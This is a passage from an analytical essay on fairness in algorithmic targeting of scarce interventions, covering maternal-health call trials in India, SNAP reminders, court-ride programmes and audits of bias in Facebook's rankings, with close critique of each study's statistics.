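The 32% estimate may be too high. The trial measured each group's decline from its own starting point, and the Whittle group happened to start with 3,571 listeners, against 3,661 in the group without calls. The published figures work out to a total of about 23,680 weeks of listening in each of the three groups, so the Whittle group caught up from a lower start but did not listen more overall. The estimate is fair if the shortfall of 90 listeners would have lasted without calls, but some of the shortfall would have disappeared anyway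 if it was partly due to chance variation in a single week.

Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues report a later trial that balanced the groups' starting states and compared two ways of training the model that predicts the probabilities. Two-stage learning trains the model to predict each woman's behaviour as accurately as possible, then calculates the indices. Decision-focused learning trains the same kind of model to maximise the listening that its ranking would produce, which off-policy evaluation estimates from old logs. An error about a woman who would never be near the top of the list has little effect on the ranking, so decision-focused learning may leave it uncorrected.

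The trial ran for six weeks with 3,000 women in each group. Two of the groups each received 300 calls a week.

| Trial and method | Calls | Weeks of listening saved | Reduction in the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, round robin | about 1,575 | 101 | 5% |
| First trial, Whittle index | about 1,575 | 622 | 32% |
| Second trial, two-stage | 1,800 | 181 | 10% |
| Second trial, decision-focused | 1,800 | 560 | 31% |

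The Whittle policy in the first trial and the two-stage policy in the second both predicted behaviour and then ranked women. The two-stage policy saved far less listening per call, which is another reason to suspect that the first result was inflated. The 31% for decision-focused learning is better evidence, and a comparison during SAHELI's ordinary use supports it. Over 12 weeks, the decline in listening was 30.5% smaller in a cohort of 5,000 women than in a similar group that got no calls. The two groups had started with equal numbers of listeners.

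Changing how the model learns also changes who gets called. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, trained a two-stage model and a decision-focused model on records from the round-robin group. Those calls had done little for the women who received them, but they made good training data because they followed the order of enrolment rather than predictions about the women. The decision-focused model picked far fewer women who had already given birth (2.8%, against 13% for the two-stage model). The incomes of the women chosen did not differ significantly between the two models.

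### From listening to health

Listening matters to ARMMAN because it expects mothers to act on what they hear. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, tested this with 34,453 participants, whom they assigned at random to receive decision-focused calls or none. Interviewers later surveyed 701 women who had answered a live call and 850 women in the other group whom the algorithm would have chosen. These are the three results that the researchers highlight, from the first two of the study's three cohorts:

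| Answer | Without calls | With calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.04 |
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.10 |
| "Correct" answer on the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect. The survey had 23 questions, so about one would probably have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Two did, and the iron question was not one of them. Dasgupta and colleagues found no significant effect in the third cohort, which they attribute to its higher rate of listening even without calls. This explanation is plausible because the messages repeat important information, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

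The birth-weight result is hard to interpret because the measure seems to depend more on the baby's weight than on the mother's memory. Only answers of 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more counted as correct, so a mother who accurately remembered a lower weight would have scored zero. Dasgupta and colleagues treat the result as a sign of knowledge, but 99% of women in both groups said they knew their baby's weight.

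The two groups were also selected somewhat differently. The survey left out the women who were chosen for a live call but did not answer it, about 23% of those chosen. The other group still included women who would have ignored such a call, although everyone had to answer the phone to be surveyed.

The study therefore modestly supports the idea that more listening leads to better health habits. The results are averages over all the mothers, so they can't show whether an extra week of listening helps a poor woman with little schooling more than a better-off one.

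### Which mothers received the calls

In the first week of the first trial, the Whittle policy chose women from only four clusters, all with a high predicted chance of success, while round robin chose women from 20. By the seventh week, 31% of the non-listeners the Whittle policy had called in the first week were listening, compared with 14% under round robin.

ARMMAN's staff were less happy about which women got the calls. In interviews for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, they told Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) that the algorithm was giving similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. ARMMAN gives each mother a score from 0 to 3, with one point each for education below a set level, income below a set level and not owning a phone. It has found that this score is closely related to later health. In data from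 2021, many of the calls went to mothers with scores of 0 or 1, who usually have other sources of help.

Of the 2,127 mothers in the data who were eligible for calls, 597 had risk scores of 2 or 3, so a lottery would have sent about 72% of the calls to lower-risk mothers. Their share of the calls therefore doesn't show that the algorithm favoured them. The complaint is that the reward gave the system no incentive to call higher-risk mothers more often than a lottery would.

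Verma, Singh and colleagues found a more favourable pattern when they checked SAHELI in regular use. Women with little or no formal education made up 5.5% of those called, against 2.8% of everyone enrolled. Families earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up almost 40% of those called and about 30% of those enrolled. The two findings are compatible, because poor women can be overrepresented among those called and still receive a minority of the calls. But the check covered only two of the three parts of the risk score, leaving out phone ownership, the part most likely to affect whether the log records a woman as listening.

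There is still a strong case for maximising total listening. About 90% of the mothers in mMitra live below the World Bank's poverty line, so few of those with low risk scores are well off. The round-robin trial suggests that when calls are shared out in turn, most of them can change nothing. Women who miss out still receive the recorded messages and can ask for a live call. SAHELI also helped the least engaged women most. Over three months, the quarter of women who had listened least beforehand gained an average of 39 seconds of listening over similar women without calls, compared with 12 seconds for the whole cohort. The averages are small partly because most women in the cohort would not have received a call.

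This argument, like the one for calling only the younger patients in the invented clinic, depends on a response being worth the same to everyone. But a high-risk mother may gain much more than others from the same message.

### Learning the reward from managers' instructions

The programme could act on the staff's concern by changing the reward. If a week in which a mother listens is worth R₁ and a week in which she doesn't is worth R₀, her Whittle index is the earlier formula multiplied by R₁ − R₀. To give Bhavna the same index as Asha, the programme would have to value a week of Bhavna's listening at about 2.3 times a week of Asha's. Nobody could set such numbers by hand for thousands of women, and simple rules can go badly wrong.

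Jain and colleagues tried one that gave lower-risk mothers a reward of 0.3 whether they listened or not, which made those mothers' index zero. The reward for higher-risk mothers stayed at 1 if they listened and 0 if they didn't. In simulations, 388 of the 597 higher-risk mothers then had no chance of ever getting a call. The rule had moved calls to higher-risk mothers, but the system still ranked them by how much listening a call would produce, and the same women kept ranking highest.

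Their alternative, called WHIRL, uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from examples of good decisions. A manager of the live calls can't say which of 2,127 women to call in each of ten weeks, but can look at a summary and give an instruction such as "move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3". The method then proceeds as follows:

1. It goes back through the ten weeks of records and reassigns calls at random from women in the first groups to women in the second. The edited records serve as the examples.
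2. It searches for the reward values, separate for each woman and state, that would make a Whittle policy most likely to produce those examples.
3. It simulates the next ten weeks under the old and new rewards and shows the manager who would gain and lose calls. The manager can accept the new rewards or give another instruction.

With the learned rewards, only 7 of the 597 higher-risk mothers had no chance of a call. Much of the improvement probably comes from the random reassignment in the first step, which spreads calls widely within the group. At the 71 calls a week in these data, all 597 women could be called once in ten weeks, so the hand-made reward must have led to many repeat calls. SAHELI's designers had already found that a first call got 30% of non-listeners to listen again, while a repeat call three weeks later got only 20%, and they made mothers wait 12 weeks between calls. The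 same wait in the simulation would probably have spread the calls out, and might have done nearly as well as the learned rewards.

The simulated gains in listening were small for most instructions:

| Group that received more calls | Change in calls to the group | Change in its listening |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk mothers, moving at most 30 calls a week | +18% | +0.3% |
| Mothers who do not speak Marathi | +16% | +0.4% |
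| Mothers with less education | +25% | +0.4% |
| Mothers who do not own their phone | +54% | +1% |
| Mothers with the largest predicted response to a call | +260% | +11% |

With only 71 calls a week for 2,127 women, even 54% more calls to a group reaches few of its members, so its average was unlikely to change much. The last row is an exception because its women were selected for their response and far more calls were moved. All of these figures come from simulations that use estimated probabilities, and no mother has received a call because of a learned reward. If the estimates are wrong for women who share phones, the simulated results for those women will also be wrong.

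Managers can also use WHIRL to change what counts as success. Because the messages repeat, a mother who listens one week in three may miss little, and a regular listener may learn nothing new from a fourth week in a row. The original reward counts all these weeks equally, which favours women like Asha. Jain and colleagues therefore included the last three weeks of listening in the state and simulated an instruction to move calls to women who had missed all three messages, or had heard only one and not the latest. Fewer women then missed all three, and fewer heard all three. Such a policy might not raise total listening much, but more women would hear at least some of the advice.

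### Sharing the calls between groups

Another approach keeps the same reward but changes how the system combines it across groups. In *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) divide the calls between groups, then use the Whittle index within each group. They consider two objectives. Maximin maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, and maximum Nash welfare maximizes the product of the groups' rewards.

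In a small example from the paper, there are two calls to give out to two groups. With b calls, group 1 has a reward of 2b + 1 and group 2 has a reward of 4(b + 1).

| Objective | Calls to group 1 | Calls to group 2 | Reward of group 1 | Reward of group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Nash welfare | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Maximin | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

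Under Nash welfare, each call goes to the group whose reward it would raise by the largest proportion. The first call would triple group 1's reward and double group 2's, so group 1 gets it. The second would raise group 1's reward by two thirds but still double group 2's, so group 2 gets it. Under maximin, each call goes to the group with the lowest reward, even if the call would achieve very little there. In one of Killian and colleagues' simulations, maximin gave calls to two groups that hardly responded to them. The experiment on student-aid reminders described earlier showed a similar weakness in contacting the least responsive people first.

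Nash welfare has a further advantage when the log misses responses. If the log records only half of one group's listening, the product is halved for every possible division of calls, so the best division stays the same. Maximising the total can give the under-recorded group too few calls, as it did in the invented clinic, and maximin might give it too many.

Killian and colleagues simulated a programme modelled on maternal health calls, with 200 mothers and 60 calls a week for 20 weeks. Compared with the ordinary Whittle policy, the equitable policies lost at most 15% of total reward and made the groups' outcomes two to four times more equal by the Gini index. The loss was modest, but the test was easier than ARMMAN's problem. The simulated programme could call 30% of the mothers each week, compared with about 3% in Jain and colleagues' data, and the researchers made the groups differ in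 how they responded to calls, without reference to income or education.

*New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes* (2024) applied the same objectives to a simulated American diabetes programme with six groups defined by age and sex. The equitable policies reduced differences between groups by up to 85%. Maximin needed about 45 contacts a month to get 200 of 300 patients to a healthy blood-sugar level, compared with 30 for the ordinary policy. Nash welfare needed almost no extra contacts. The researchers had to assume how strongly each age group would respond, so these figures are illustrative rather than forecasts.

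Methods that adjust for demographic groups require the programme to know who belongs to which group. ARMMAN does not collect caste or religion for mMitra, which protects women's privacy but prevents anyone from checking whether calls favour one caste over another. Its larger programme, Kilkari, has no demographic data available. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) cites earlier research in which women who were more marginalised benefited from more repeat call attempts, and suggests that reducing the number of attempts needed could narrow inequalities. Researchers can tell from the Kilkari records whether women who used to listen little now listen more, but not whether those women are marginalised.

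## Benefit reminders and ride vouchers: the cost of serving groups more equally

Households that receive SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, must complete a short interview every year to show that they still qualify. Those that miss it lose their benefits, even if they remain eligible. In a San Francisco pilot, clients could sign up for a text reminder of the deadline. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, used data from the pilot to examine why a policy that texts the households with the most to gain might help white clients more than others.

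Unlike ARMMAN's log, the SNAP data contain both the interview that the reminder prompts and the result that matters, the next year's benefits, so Zhou could study them separately.

### The encouragement model

A text message cannot renew anyone's benefits. It can only make a household more likely to complete the interview. Zhou's encouragement model therefore splits the value of a reminder into two parts:

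s(x) = κ(x) · τ(x)

Here x is a household's features, κ(x) is how much a reminder raises its probability of completing the interview, and τ(x) is how much completing the interview raises its later benefits. The product s(x) = κ(x)τ(x) is the expected gain from sending the reminder. If the city can text only a tenth of its clients, texting the tenth with the highest s(x) produces the largest total gain.

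That ranking can favour people who are easy to prompt over people who would gain more from the interview. Here are two invented groups:

| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the interview without a reminder | 60% | 50% |
| Completes the interview with a reminder | 70% | 55% |
| Value of completing the interview | $1,200 | $1,800 |
| Expected gain from a reminder | $120 | $90 |

The city would text group P first, although the interview is worth 50% more to group Q. Texting every household would widen the gap in completed interviews from 10 percentage points to 15, even though both groups would be better off.

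The model assumes that a reminder affects benefits only through the interview, and that households with the same recorded features are comparable whether or not they complete it. The second assumption is doubtful. A household whose income has risen may skip the interview because it knows it no longer qualifies. It would have lost its benefits anyway, but the model would count the loss as an effect of the missed interview and overestimate τ.

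### The San Francisco data

Zhou compared white clients with all other clients. Large estimated benefits from the interview were more common among nonwhite clients. Estimated responses to a reminder were generally weak, but strong ones were more common among white clients.

Clients' response and benefit were also more weakly correlated among nonwhite clients, with a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.68 among white clients. A weaker correlation can lower the average value of a reminder even if the average response and benefit are the same. Suppose the interview is worth $1,000 to half of a group and $2,000 to the other half, while a reminder raises completion by 2 percentage points in one half and 10 in the other. The average reminder is worth $110 if the people with more to gain respond more, but only $70 if they respond less.

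Zhou then looked at which clients a policy would text if it ranked them by s(x). Among those chosen, white and nonwhite clients stood to gain similar amounts from the interview, but nonwhite clients responded less to the reminder, and this held across a wide range of budgets. Zhou concludes that the gap in response accounts for almost all of the difference in what reminders achieve for the two groups. Language barriers, childcare and trouble scheduling the interview are possible reasons for the lower response, though the study doesn't test them.

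If that is right, the remedy is better outreach, such as help with booking the interview. A local office can change its outreach much more easily than the eligibility rules. Targeting itself did not make nonwhite clients worse off. Zhou estimated that texting at least the highest-ranked quarter of clients would improve average outcomes in both groups, compared with sending no reminders or letting clients sign up themselves.

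The reliability of these estimates depends on how clients came to receive the reminders. Zhou says the data came from a randomised trial, but also describes a pilot that clients could opt into. If clients chose whether to get a text, the more organised ones may have signed up, in which case some of the reminder's apparent effect would be due to differences between clients.

### Rides to court

Unlike text reminders, rides cost too much to offer to everyone. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) studied a hypothetical programme that would drive clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to court. Some people miss their court dates because they have no way to get there, and a missed date can lead to arrest and weeks in jail.

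The researchers had records of 65,193 court dates from 2017 to 2023. They used the earlier years to estimate each later client's chance of attending without help, assumed that everyone who got a ride would attend, and priced rides at $5 per mile in each direction. To get the most attendances from a fixed budget, a policy should rank clients by the gain per dollar:

(chance of attending with a ride − chance without one) / cost of the ride

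This favours people who live near the courthouse. Suppose all clients have a 25% chance of missing court without a ride. For $80, the office could drive one client who lives eight miles away, preventing an average of 0.25 missed court dates, or four clients who live two miles away, preventing an average of one. Vietnamese clients in Santa Clara tend to live farther from the court than white clients. With a budget of $50,000 a year, the policy would spend an average of $6.86 on each white client and $4.54 on each Vietnamese client.

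The study assumes that a ride guarantees attendance. This removes the distinction between uplift and the level of response, because the clients most likely to miss court then gain the most from a ride. The 2022 draft of *Learning to Be Fair* cites a clinical trial in which offering rides to medical appointments without targeting may not have raised attendance. If Vietnamese clients more often miss court for reasons other than transport, equal spending would reduce total attendance by more than the study suggests.

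### Stating preferences instead of imposing a rule

A common response to such a gap is to require equal spending on each group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues object that this fixes the answer before anyone has seen what it costs. They propose asking the people responsible, or the public, how many attendances they would give up for more equal spending, and then finding the policy that best fits the answer. In its simplest form, the policy maximises:

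U(π) = E[attendance] − Σ_g λ_g · | E[spending on group g] − E[spending on everyone] |

E[...] is the average per client under policy π, the sum runs over the groups, and λ_g is the penalty on unequal spending. If λ_g is 0.004, the planners would give up 4 attendances per 1,000 clients to bring one group's average spending a dollar closer to the overall average. Setting λ_g to zero maximises attendance, and a high enough value makes spending equal. The attendance term can also give extra weight to clients who often encounter the police, since a warrant is more likely to put them in jail.

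Attendance and spending are both weighted sums of the probabilities of offering each kind of client each form of help, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can be used to find all the probabilities at once. With 1,000 kinds of client, ten groups and five forms of help, this took a second or two.

The researchers surveyed 297 Americans who matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents read about an imaginary place with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white clients, where Black clients lived farther from court. They then chose among five policies that divided the money differently. Each policy achieved the most court attendances possible for its division. The vast majority accepted fewer attendances to spend more on Black clients. Democrats and Republicans chose roughly equal spending on average, but members of each party disagreed widely.

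*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from an earlier survey of 144 people, in which only 19% picked the policy that kept the most people out of jail.

The surveys are reasonable evidence that many people care about more than total attendance, but weak evidence for any particular λ. Equal spending was the middle of the five options in the later survey, and people often choose the middle option when they are unsure. The respondents were also members of the general public, not people waiting for a court date. Because opinions varied so much, someone still has to decide whose preferences count.

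The researchers also simulated a new programme that has no past data on rides and must learn who benefits as it goes. It had $5,000 for 1,000 white and Vietnamese clients and could give each one a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. They tested three bandit methods:

- upper confidence bound (UCB), which acts on optimistic estimates of what each form of help achieves
- Thompson sampling, which acts on estimates drawn at random from the plausible range
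- ε-greedy, which usually follows the best current estimate but sometimes tries an action at random

All three lost much less utility during learning than random assignment did. UCB and Thompson sampling also produced better final policies for a given amount of data. The table gives the amount by which average spending on Vietnamese clients fell short of the $5 average for everyone:

| Learning method | Shortfall with no penalty | Shortfall with a penalty |
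|---|---|---|
| UCB | $3.36 | $2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | $2.19 | $1.21 |
| ε-greedy | $2.38 | $1.29 |

The penalty cut the shortfall by about a dollar each time, but the learning method mattered as much. UCB with the penalty spent slightly less on Vietnamese clients than Thompson sampling did without it.

These figures may be out of date. They are identical to those in the 2022 draft, which used an older set of 22,283 cases, and their table lists λ as 0.004, while the published text gives 0.0006. The direction of the effect is probably right, since a penalty on unequal spending should reduce the inequality, but the sizes are uncertain.

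### What different fairness rules ask for

A smaller example makes it easier to compare rules. Suppose a court office has 100 rides to give out, and 200 city clients and 200 rural clients have court dates. Without rides, 160 city clients and 140 rural clients would attend. Each ride adds an average of 0.15 attendances if a city client takes it and 0.10 if a rural client does, perhaps because rural clients more often miss court for work. City clients accept three quarters of the rides they are offered, and rural clients accept half. A declined offer doesn't use up a ride.

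| Rule | City rides | Rural rides | City attendances | Rural attendances | Extra attendances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most attendances | 100 | 0 | 175 | 140 | 15 |
| Equal offers | 60 | 40 | 169 | 144 | 13 |
| Equal take-up | 50 | 50 | 167.5 | 145 | 12.5 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | 0 | 100 | 160 | 150 | 10 |

Splitting the rides evenly results in 2.5 fewer attendances, a loss of one-sixth of the possible gain. Each extra rural attendance means 1.5 fewer city attendances. An even split makes sense only if a rural attendance is worth at least 1.5 times as much as a city one, or if dividing the rides evenly has value in itself.

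The loss in total attendances is often smaller in practice because clients within a group differ. An office that moves a few rides can take them from the city clients who gain least and give them to the rural clients who gain most. In a simulation in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, the policy that produced the most attendances added 730 and gave about 30% of vouchers to Black residents. Raising their share to 50% reduced the added attendances to 710, a loss of under 3%. As with the pharmacy's frontier, it is useful to know how much one group loses for each gain to the other.

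The **equal actions** rule requires the system to offer help to the same share of each group. Meta's target for housing adverts similarly concerns who sees them. The rule leaves plenty of room for personalisation. Zhou proves that the best policy under it ranks people within their own group and prompts the same top fraction of each. The operator can check compliance without knowing how anyone will respond. For the same reason, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that adding a preference for equal spending did not raise their upper bound on the data needed to learn a good policy.

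When a service isn't scarce, providing it at equal rates can hurt people in every group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* uses the example of diabetes screening, which is worthwhile only for patients whose risk is above about 1.5%. In US survey data, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients were above that level. Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would mean testing white patients with a risk as low as 1% and turning away Asian patients with a risk of up to 2.5%. Compared with screening everyone above 1.5%, this would leave some people in both groups worse off, and nobody would gain a test they needed.

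**Equal take-up.** Here the policy must prompt the less responsive group more, so it needs a good estimate of κ(x). Without a limit on the number of reminders, Zhou's rule is to prompt a person in the group with higher take-up if

κ(x) · [τ(x) − λ/p] > 0

where p is that group's share of the population and λ is the price of unequal take-up. For the other group, the minus sign becomes a plus. If texts are free and help everyone, the best policy without this rule already texts everyone, so the group that is behind has nothing more to gain. The rule can then narrow the gap only by withholding texts from the group that is ahead. In the SNAP example, cutting off all of group P would lower its completion rate from 70% to 60%. Group Q would stay at 55%, so the gap would remain and no household in Q would gain anything.

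Equal take-up makes more sense when the prompted step is a burden. Zhou's *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning* applies the same model to supervised release before trial, where judges decide whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation. In *Mind the Gap*, small changes to the scoring rule could more than halve the difference in supervision between groups with little loss in outcomes. People who avoid supervision benefit, even if nobody in the other group is better off.

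*Responsible Uplift Modeling* (Idan and Li, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which Amazon offers the same share of Black and other customers a coupon for Whole Foods, its grocery chain, for joining a new service. Because Black neighbourhoods have fewer premium grocery stores, the coupon is worth less to people there and fewer of them join. A rule requiring equal average outcomes would require the policy to make up for this difference.

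Their method trains a neural network to predict each person's outcome with and without an offer, and penalises differences between groups in the predicted outcomes. They tested it on data from a marketing campaign, with men and women as the groups, and from a door-to-door campaign to reduce prejudice against transgender people, with age groups. These are estimates from held-out records:

| Data | Good outcomes, no penalty | Imbalance, no penalty | Good outcomes, with penalty | Imbalance, with penalty |
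|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 60% | 0.26 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Door-to-door campaign | 83% | 0.19 | 83% | 0.04 |

Making outcomes more equal barely reduced the total on these data, probably because many different choices of whom to treat gave nearly the same total. The method does depend on accurate predictions, though. Idan and Li warn that beyond a certain point, a stronger penalty makes the predictions so poor that the imbalance grows again.

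In the ride example, rides alone cannot make outcomes equal. Even if rural clients get all 100 rides, they have only 150 court attendances, compared with 160 for city clients. The office could close the remaining gap by ending a reminder service that accounted for 10 of the city attendances, but that would not get any more rural clients to court.

Maximising the worst-off group's result never requires that cut but can still allow it, because it doesn't count city clients' losses as long as they stay level or ahead. A designer should therefore use total attendance to break ties. The main drawback, as in the maternal health simulations, is that this approach can direct a lot of resources to a group that responds very little.

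None of these rules matters much if the budget covers everyone who would benefit. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that persuading judges not to issue warrants for missed court dates might keep more people out of jail than any way of dividing up the rides.

### Group membership as an input

The diabetes example also provides the best argument for including a person's group in a policy's inputs. The researchers trained models on survey and laboratory data from about 18,000 American adults. The model that used only age and body mass index gave one hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of 1.15%, below the threshold for screening, when the true rate for such patients was close to 2%. It gave a 40-year-old white patient a risk of 1.9% when the true rate was 1.3%. Overall, leaving out race and ethnicity meant that nearly 14% of Asian patients missed a test they would benefit from,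 and about 9% of white patients had one that wasn't worthwhile for them. Adding race and ethnicity removed these errors.

An example from Zhou seems to point the other way. In an invented population, location affected how people responded to a prompt but not how much the treatment helped them. Removing location from the policy reduced the gap in prompting between groups from 0.123 to 0.009 and lowered the policy's value by only 1.4%. In the diabetes model, race and ethnicity predicted who needed a test, whereas location in Zhou's example predicted who was easy to reach. Before including a feature, an operator should find out whether it mainly predicts need or ease of reach, though in real data it may predict both.

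Giving a model group membership also can't correct a faulty outcome measure. When the researchers trained the diabetes model on doctors' diagnoses instead of blood tests, it underestimated risk most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it included race and ethnicity as inputs. People who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed, which is the same problem as the clinic's lost responses.

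US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentionally basing a decision on a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is an unjustified difference in effects. A policy that never uses race can still fail the disparate impact test if a feasible alternative would do less harm to a minority. Idan and Li offer their method as a way to find such alternatives. But their policy can use protected characteristics to decide whom to treat, so it might reduce disparate impact while inviting a claim of disparate treatment. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* notes that explicit use of race often faces heightened legal scrutiny, which is very hard to satisfy.

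One possible compromise is to use group membership when training and checking a policy, but not when making individual decisions. Zhou's version averages the score over the groups a person might belong to, given their other features. Someone whose address and language suggest membership of a disadvantaged group would still get a higher score, so this may not satisfy people who object to race-based decisions in principle. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that public agencies can also turn to geography or income. For rides, distance from the court is an obvious choice because it makes some clients expensive to serve.

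Using group membership as an input can cause problems even where the law allows it. Medical tools that use race may encourage the belief that racial groups are inherently different, and some patients already distrust the health system. Broad categories can also be too crude to help. The "nonwhite" category in the SNAP study includes both English-speaking Black households and Chinese-speaking households, and a text in English would probably work very differently for them. If language is the barrier, recording each client's preferred language would help the office more than recording race.

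## Facebook's feed and friend suggestions: quick clicks as biased evidence

In the cases so far, the policy served the same people whose responses were logged. On a social network, one person's clicks also affect how many people see someone else's posts. If white users tend to scroll past their Black friends' posts, a system trained on those clicks will rank the posts lower, and Black users will lose readers.

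Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that quick clicks are poor evidence of what users want. People rely more on stereotypes and gut reactions when they choose quickly, so their quick choices are more prejudiced than their considered ones. A ranking system trained on quick choices should therefore learn more prejudice than one trained on considered choices. The researchers tested this with laboratory experiments and audits of Facebook's News Feed, which orders friends' posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends.

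The researchers had no access to Facebook's code, and their study does not establish that the feed or friend suggestions used reinforcement learning. It concerns ranking systems trained on engagement, which predict how a user will respond to each item and put the items most likely to engage the user first. A reward model trained on the same clicks would have the same problem.

### A penalty that does not cancel

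The argument fits in one line:

log-odds of a click = u − b · g

Here u is how much the viewer values the post, and g is 1 if its author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise. The penalty b is larger when people choose quickly. (Agan and colleagues multiply u by 1 − b·g instead. That would raise the click rate of out-group posts whenever it is below 50%, because u is then negative, so subtracting the penalty fits their argument better.)

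The penalty b depends on who wrote a post, so it doesn't cancel when the system compares posts, as a viewer's general tendency to click less does. Ranking can also magnify the penalty. If a viewer clicks on 20% of one friend's posts and 18% of another's, and the system knows nothing else about the posts, it will rank every post by the second friend below every post by the first.

A comparison of average rewards for white and Black viewers, like the pharmacy study's comparison of women and men, could miss this entirely. The operator has to group the results by author, because here the authors miss out, rather than the viewers as in the delivery of job adverts. A penalty of equal strength on both sides can still hurt a minority more. If 80% of a Muslim user's friends are Hindu and 10% of a Hindu user's friends are Muslim, the penalty affects most of the Muslim user's potential readers and few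 of the Hindu user's.

### Choosing films in a hurry

In the first experiment, 981 American adults each chose four films from a list of 42 and received a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a real review under a randomly assigned name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes, with a clock that counted down in milliseconds and a warning that this was not much time. The others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. A reviewer counted as "own-group" if the name matched the participant's race or gender.

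A second experiment repeated this with 753 white men. After each experiment, the researchers trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, then used both to rank films for the same held-out participants.

| Experiment and conditions | Own-group lead in people's choices | Own-group lead in the model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First, unhurried | 0.9 points | 1.0 places |
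| First, rushed | 3.0 points | 2.7 places |
| Second, unhurried | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| Second, rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

The first experiment supports the theory. Hurrying added 2.1 percentage points to the own-group lead, with a standard error of 1.0, against a base of about 18% for out-group reviewers. (The paper's text gives the unhurried lead as 1.4 points, but its regression gives 0.9.)

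The second experiment doesn't support it. The lead was slightly smaller among the rushed men, and neither lead was clearly different from zero. Yet the model trained on rushed choices still favoured own-group reviewers more. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and can expose a bias too small to detect in the raw data. In a simulation where own-group posts had a 1-point higher click rate, a test on 50 observations gave an average p-value of 0.42 for the clicks and 0.09 for the model's predictions.

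The lower p-value is misleading, though. A model learns whatever difference its training sample contains, and a test on the predictions doesn't account for the uncertainty in that difference. Even if the simulation had contained no bias, the same test would have found a "significant" difference about two thirds of the time. The men's rankings may therefore reflect a chance pattern in the training sample. Such a pattern would still lower some reviewers' rankings, but it wouldn't be evidence that hurrying caused the bias.

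More data could settle this. In a trial registration also called *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned a repeat with 3,200 white men. Half of them would be in a comparison where the rushed participants get only one minute. The registration was last updated in July 2025 and contains no results.

A third experiment tested how a biased ranking affects later choices. All 757 participants were white men choosing in a hurry, and they saw the films either in random order or as ranked by the model trained on the second experiment's rushed choices. The model placed own-group reviewers about eight places higher. The own-group lead in choices rose from about 1 point with the random order to about 4 with the ranking, so both the ranking and the participants' own choices put out-group reviewers at a disadvantage.

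### The audits in the United States and India

Between March and October 2020, research assistants held video calls with 662 American Facebook users, who shared their screens and scrolled through the first 60 posts in their feeds. The users rated each post from a person from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the assistant noted the poster's apparent race. Of these users, 436 also went through 60 friend suggestions and rated how familiar each person was. A similar audit of about 200 users in India compared Hindus and Muslims.

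The table shows how many places higher own-group content ranked after adjusting for users' ratings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Audit | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 (0.78 to 1.60) | −0.24 (−0.66 to 0.19) |
| United States, reweighted to match the population | 1.19 (0.38 to 2.01) | 0.35 (−0.52 to 1.23) |
| India, by religion | 1.11 (0.33 to 1.89) | 0.15 (−0.53 to 0.84) |

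A lead of 1.19 places out of 60 is small but not trivial. In the United States, 19.2% of own-group posts were among the first ten, compared with 16.9% of out-group posts. A post moved up about as much when its author shared the user's race as when the user's rating rose by 0.7 standard deviations. In India, own-group and out-group posts were about equally likely to reach the first ten.

American users rated own-group and out-group posts almost equally, so their stated preferences don't explain the gap. They might have hidden a preference for their own race, but none of the 50 participants who were asked to guess the study's purpose mentioned race. A more serious possibility is that News Feed favours close friends, who are more often of the same race. The gap was about the same for posts from people outside the user's family, but this doesn't rule out an effect of close friendship.

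Agan and colleagues also looked for a double penalty on Facebook. Own-group posts made up 50.5% of the first ten in the feed and 59.9% of the ten that users had most recently reacted to or commented on. These shares may not be comparable. The paper's other figures imply that the 50.5% includes company posts in the total, and that own-group friends wrote about 63% of the first ten posts from people. If the 59.9% excludes company posts, it should be compared with the 63%, and that comparison shows no extra penalty from users' reactions.

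### Is speed the reason?

The audits give good evidence of a gap in News Feed in 2020, but much weaker evidence that quick choices caused it. In a survey of 300 people, users reported thinking harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, but the difference was modest (0.22 standard deviations on a combined measure).

The products differ in other ways. News Feed orders posts from people the user has already friended, and it can learn from years of reactions to each friend. People You May Know mostly suggests people the user has never interacted with on Facebook, so it may depend more on mutual friends than on past clicks. Users also answered different questions about the two products, since being familiar with someone isn't the same as wanting them as a friend. That difference probably matters little, because the friend suggestions showed almost no gap even before any adjustment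 for familiarity.

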